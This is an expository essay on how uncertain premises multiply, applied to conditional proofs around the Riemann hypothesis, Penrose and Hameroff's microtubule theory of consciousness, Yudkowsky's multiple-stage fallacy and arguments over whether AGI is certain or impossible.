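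People who checked the proof had to make sure it contained no hidden "if". In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein reports scanning every file for unproved assumptions and finding that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. With help from AI systems, he also wrote a guide for human readers. Its draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof establishes the hypothesis, while the guide alone would be another conditional result.

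Alpöge also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Al Jazeera that people run some fast algorithms without being certain they work, but that these algorithms do work if the generalised hypothesis is true (reprinted in the Grenada Chronicle as *Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is one such algorithm. It builds on the old fact that if *n* is prime, raising a smaller positive whole number to the power *n* − 1 and dividing by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, which shows that 91 is not prime without revealing its factors, 7 and 13.

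A few composite numbers pass for some starting numbers. For example, 341 is 11 × 31 but passes with 2. Miller used a stricter test, which every composite number fails for most starting numbers. Even so, a program that tries 2, 3, 4 and so on might have to go a long way before it reaches a starting number for which the composite fails. Eric Bach later proved that, if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, the program never has to go beyond 2 × (ln *n*)². For a number of 300 digits, that is at most about 954,000 starting numbers. The hypothesis has not been proved, so this guarantee is still conditional.

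Other results still depend on an "if" because they assume more. The extended Riemann hypothesis is a similar claim about number systems made by adding roots, such as √2, to the ordinary fractions. Alpöge wrote that he expected his method to extend to it with more time. Nine days later, Axiom Math (2026), in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, proved it for systems built from an equation whose solutions are all real numbers, such as *x*² = 2, and for some related systems.

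That is not enough for a theorem Christopher Hooley proved in 1967 about recurring decimals. The decimal for 1/7 repeats a block of six digits, 142857, the longest possible for 7. The longest possible block for 13 is twelve digits, but 1/13 repeats only six. Emil Artin had conjectured a general rule which implies that infinitely many primes behave like 7. Hooley proved this by assuming that the extended hypothesis holds for number systems containing cube roots, fifth roots and so on of 10. Two of the three solutions of *x*³ = 10 are not real numbers, and neither of the November proofs covers all the systems he needed.

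An "if" can also turn out to be false. In the nineteenth century Thomas Stieltjes and Franz Mertens studied a running total over the whole numbers, starting from 1. A number with an even number of prime factors adds 1 to the total, a number with an odd number subtracts 1, and a number with a repeated prime factor is skipped. They conjectured that after *n* numbers the total is never further from zero than √*n*. After ten numbers it is −1, and √10 is about 3.2. Mathematicians proved that if this conjecture was true, the Riemann hypothesis was too. The conjecture held as far as anyone had calculated, but in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved it false. Their result ruled out one way of proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven but could be true.

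### How doubts multiply

When nobody can prove the premises of an argument, we can still ask how likely they are to be true together. For premises A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>*n*</sub>, the probability is

P(A<sub>1</sub>) × P(A<sub>2</sub> given A<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(A<sub>*n*</sub> given all the earlier premises).

The word "given" matters because the chance of one event can depend on another. If Saturday and Sunday each have a 50% chance of rain, and the weather on one day doesn't affect the next, the chance that it rains on both days is 25%. But wet weather tends to last. If rain on Saturday raises the chance of rain on Sunday to 80%, the chance that it rains on both days is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%.

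The table shows how quickly the total falls when each premise has the same credence, assuming the earlier ones are true:

| Credence in each premise | 3 premises | 6 premises | 10 premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Someone who is 90% sure of each of six premises would normally be called confident, but the argument alone justifies only 53% confidence in the conclusion. They would need to be about 99.8% sure of each premise for the argument to justify 99% confidence. People who say that computers will *never* do something usually mean that they are at least 99% sure, and very few claims about how the brain works deserve 99.8% confidence.

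The product is the least credence the conclusion can have, and the true figure may be higher. Suppose six premises at 0.8 give 26%. In the remaining 74% of cases at least one premise is false, but the conclusion might be true for some other reason. If the chance of that is 40%, the conclusion's total probability is

0.26 + 0.74 × 0.40 = 0.56.

If the chance is only 2%, the total is about 28%. We can't tell from the argument which of these totals is closer, because it contains no information about what happens when its premises fail. A critic who refutes one step removes a reason to believe that computers can never match brains, but doesn't thereby show that they can.

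### Penrose and Hameroff's proposal

Penrose's theory of the brain depends on an unusually long chain of premises, some of which researchers have tested. In the 1990s he and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, proposed that consciousness depends on quantum events in microtubules. These are hollow protein tubes, about 25 nanometres wide, that help cells keep their shape and move materials around.

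A commenter on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 10.5* suggested that Penrose only meant to rule out algorithms that people can understand. Aaronson replied that Penrose explicitly wanted no algorithm of any kind to be able to simulate people. Otherwise, Aaronson said, Penrose would have had no reason to speculate about gravity and microtubules.

The proposal shows that computers can never match brains only if all of these are true:

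1. Human mathematical understanding is uncomputable.
2. Gravity makes quantum superpositions collapse.
3. The results of these collapses are uncomputable.
4. Superpositions in microtubules last long enough for gravity to collapse them.
5. Neurons use the results when people think.
6. No artificial device can use the same process.

**Uncomputable understanding.** Penrose's reason for this premise was his argument from Gödel's theorem, which needs people to know that their own reasoning is sound.

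In a superposition, a particle is, roughly speaking, in two places at once. When someone measures it, they find it in only one of them, and physicists disagree about why. Penrose suggested that gravity is the cause, because each possible position of an object curves space and time differently and the difference can't last long. He estimated that a superposition lasts about *ħ*/*E*, where *ħ* is a constant from quantum theory and *E* measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ in their gravity. A proton would stay in superposition for more than ten million years, but a water droplet a thousandth of a millimetre in radius would last about a tenth of a second.

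Some versions of this idea predict that collapsing particles give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for it with a detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and reported in 2021 that they found too little for the simplest version to be right. In 2022 several of the same physicists concluded that a theory of consciousness based on that version was highly implausible. Penrose's own version does not have to predict the radiation, so this premise remains open.

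**Uncomputable results.** Penrose's formula predicts roughly when a collapse happens, but not which of the two positions the object ends up in. In standard quantum theory the result is random, and a computer can calculate the odds. Penrose suggested that some uncomputable influence determines the result, but he had no theory of it and no experiment has found any sign of one. A new theory of gravity would not necessarily include such an influence. When a commenter suggested that quantum gravity might allow more powerful computation, Aaronson replied that changing the physics doesn't always make computers more powerful. For example, a version of quantum mechanics that uses quaternions, numbers with four components, has the same computational power as the ordinary version. He considered the computational power of quantum gravity an important question with hardly any concrete results.

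**Lasting superpositions.** Most of the published argument has been about this premise. In one version of the theory, about 20 billion tubulin proteins, the building blocks of microtubules, have to stay in superposition together for 25 milliseconds. Water molecules and charged atoms constantly collide with them, and such disturbances destroy superpositions, a process known as decoherence. If that happens before the 25 milliseconds are up, gravity can't end the superposition as the theory requires.

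In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds, 250 billion times too short. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled an electrical disturbance in two separate places along the tube, whereas the theory was about tiny differences in the shape of each protein. With this and other corrections, they obtained between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds.

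Even the longer of these times is too short by a factor of 250. Hagan and his co-authors argued that ordered water around the microtubules, a surrounding gel and energy from the cell could make up the difference, but these are possibilities rather than measured effects. In 2009, chemists including Laura McKemmish and Jeffrey Reimers argued that tubulin could not switch between shapes as the theory required, and Hameroff and Penrose have since based the theory on other properties of the protein.

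In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues reported that energy absorbed from light travels about 6.6 nanometres through microtubules, further than expected, and that anaesthetics reduce this distance. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues found evidence that many molecules in a microtubule can emit ultraviolet light collectively at room temperature, which is a quantum effect. But molecules absorb and emit this light within billionths of a second, and the theory requires superpositions that last millions of times longer.

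**Use by neurons.** Also in 2024, Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. The rats took about a minute longer than usual to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Wiest regards this as support for the theory, and it does suggest that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia. But neurons also need microtubules for ordinary transport, so the drug could have delayed unconsciousness without any quantum effect.

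In a 2006 paper whose abstract appears in the comments on Aaronson's post, Abninder Litt and colleagues argued that quantum effects have the wrong timing for the brain's information processing, and that no psychological evidence suggests mathematical thinking needs a quantum explanation. They also quoted the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who thought quantum coherence in microtubules explained about as much as "pixie dust in the synapses".

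**No artificial device.** This premise is probably the weakest of the six, and Penrose did not defend it. In *Shadows of the Mind* he accepted that people might build an intelligent device that used the same physics as the brain, although he would not have called it a computer. Biologists already assemble microtubules in test tubes from purified tubulin. If those microtubules could do something uncomputable, engineers could start by trying to build a device from them.

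Penrose could accept this, since he only wanted to show that a device that merely runs a program cannot match the brain. Someone who cites him to show that no machine will ever match the brain also needs the premise.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying low probabilities can make almost anything look impossible. Doing this with these six premises could leave Penrose with one chance in a million of being right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls this misuse the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%.

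By the time Yudkowsky wrote, in March 2016, Trump had survived four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump went on to win the nomination. Yudkowsky did not think the original 2% was necessarily a foolish number, given how many people were surprised. He objected to how Silver reached it, and described three mistakes that people make with this method:

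- **Ignoring dependence.** A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the fifth should go up. Even people who know this tend not to raise them enough, because it is hard to imagine being that surprised.
- **Treating optional stages as necessary.** There may be several ways to reach the same result.
- **Choosing timid probabilities.** People avoid numbers close to 0 or 1. Someone who never goes above 80% will give any event with ten stages a chance of at most 11%, even if each stage is nearly certain.

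The last mistake is easy to miss because it looks like modesty. A forecaster who gives every stage too low a probability ends up too confident that the final outcome won't happen. Someone who wants that conclusion can also keep adding stages until the combined probability is low enough to support it.

Yudkowsky's other example was programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had avoided the mistakes. For instance, his estimate of the chance that the cryonics organisation would go out of business already assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had looked for other routes to revival, but all seemed far less likely than the main one. He also said he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate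 had been high enough.

Kaufman agreed that people find it hard to revise their estimates in response to surprises they only imagine, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. But he thought that breaking a big uncertain question into steps usually helps. Businesses do this when they estimate how many visitors to a website will click, then sign up, then pay, and he said these estimates are much better than guesses about the total. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had given only two examples, too few to show whether the method does more harm than good. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large prediction tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters had used the method all the time.

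Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the multiplication rule, a theorem of probability, is false. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people misuse the rule, by treating optional stages as required or failing to imagine a world where the earlier stages have already happened. This seems the right way to settle the dispute, because the arithmetic is sound and the mistakes are in the numbers people put into it.

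Penrose and Hameroff's proposal shows how much these mistakes can matter. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the claim that human understanding is uncomputable and, considering it separately, a 1% chance to the claim that collapses have uncomputable results. Multiplying these gives one in a thousand. But if human understanding really were uncomputable, the brain would have to get that ability from somewhere, and collapse would be one of the few candidates in physics. The reader might then raise the 1% to 50%, and the product would be 5%, fifty times higher. (The percentages are only for illustration.)

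If one "if" in the chain is true, another can also become less likely. For example, if ordinary proteins in a warm brain exploit an uncomputable process, it is less plausible that no engineer could ever build a device that does the same.

Penrose's general conclusion could be right even if Hameroff is wrong about microtubules, because brains might use uncomputable physics in some other structure. A fair estimate of that conclusion should therefore include the possibility that the process happens anywhere in the brain. This helps Penrose only a little, because decoherence is a problem throughout warm, wet tissue. He would also still need physics to contain an uncomputable process, and there is no evidence that it does.

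### Arguments that AGI is certain

People who say that AGI is bound to arrive also rely on a chain of premises. One version goes like this:

1. The brain's abilities result from physical processes.
2. Some program could reproduce those abilities.
3. The program would run on hardware that people can afford.
4. Researchers can find it.
5. No war, law or loss of funding will stop them for good.

An optimist who is 95% sure of each premise, given the earlier ones, should be about 77% sure of the conclusion, which is still a strong belief. The claim that AGI is *possible in principle* needs only the first two premises, so people can be much more confident of it. Many arguments about AGI go wrong because one person is defending that claim while another is attacking the argument that needs every premise.

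Sceptics can commit the multiple-stage fallacy too, by treating an optional stage, the accurate simulation of a brain, as a requirement for AGI and then listing everything that could go wrong with it. The programs that play go and prove theorems do not copy a brain, and even if the physical Church-Turing thesis were false, a program might still perform every task that people perform.

Optimists often reply that there are many routes to AGI and only one has to work. This is a good reply, but it can lead to the opposite error of overestimating the chance of success. Suppose there are four routes, each with a 50% chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, about 6%, so the chance that at least one works is 94%. If the real chance for each is 20%, the chance that at least one works is only 59%. If all four depend on the same unknown, such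 as whether anyone can afford the hardware, they may succeed or fail together, in which case four routes at 50% would give the same 50% chance as one.

People rarely write these sums down, so the error is harder to catch than Silver's. Usually someone says there are "so many ways" for something to happen, without estimating how likely any of them is or checking whether they share a weakness.

A sceptic without a proof has to argue that every route fails. Someone who is 90% sure that each of six unrelated routes will fail should be only 53% sure that all six will. A proof like Turing's avoids this problem because it covers all programs at once, including those nobody has thought of. An impossibility theorem about something brains do would therefore give much stronger support than a collection of separate doubts.

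### Chains and cables

Several different arguments could together support the claim that computers will never match brains, even if each is weak. In 1868 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that reasoning should not be like a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link, but like "a cable whose fibers may be ever so slender", so long as there are enough of them and they are closely connected. A chain of uncertain premises is usually even weaker than its weakest link, because every premise must be true. If six independent premises each have a 0.9 probability of being true, the probability that all six are true is about 0.53.

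The evidence for the conservation of energy comes from different kinds of experiment, and a mistake in one kind would not have affected the others. Independent arguments can support a conclusion in the same way. If three of them each have a 10% chance of being sound, there is about a 27% chance that at least one is (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.27).

Arguments that share a premise give much less support than independent ones. Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Denning all assumed that a machine can't use knowledge that people are unable to write down. Their arguments were therefore closer to one argument than to three, and all of them lost much of their force once programs began to learn such knowledge.

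The more recent arguments are distinct, but they contradict one another. Penrose holds that human understanding is not computation. Van Rooij and her co-authors grant that cognition is computation and assume that a suitable program exists, so if Penrose is right, their theorem rests on a false assumption. Landgrebe and Smith claim only that nobody could obtain the equations and measurements needed to model the brain's dynamics, not that those dynamics are uncomputable. Because these arguments conflict, they support their shared conclusion less than compatible arguments would.

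When two arguments for the same conclusion can't both be sound, the conflict doesn't by itself make the conclusion less likely. If each has a 10% chance of being sound, the chance that one of them is sound is 20%, slightly more than the 19% for independent arguments. But the conflict does limit how much anyone can believe them, since they can't both have a 60% chance. Evidence that strengthens one may also weaken the other. If physicists discovered an uncomputable process at work in thought, Penrose's position would be much stronger, but a proof that assumes cognition is computation would no longer apply to people.

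The arguments also reach slightly different conclusions. Penrose concludes that no program can do what a mathematician does, while the other two arguments are about whether people could ever find or construct a suitable program. All three would support the vague statement that "computers will never match us", but only Penrose's would support the strict claim that every possible program fails.

In 1966 the philosopher Antony Flew objected to piling up failed proofs of the existence of God, writing that if one leaky bucket won't hold water, there is no reason to think that ten will. Richard Swinburne, who defended such arguments, answered that leaky buckets can hold water if they are packed inside each other so that the holes don't line up. Swinburne's answer works for pieces of evidence that each make a conclusion somewhat more likely, because one piece can make up for what another lacks.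 But Flew was right about proofs with an invalid step, which a second proof can repair only by supplying the missing step. For example, Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about modelling the brain do not supply the mathematical description of human behaviour that van Rooij and colleagues would need.
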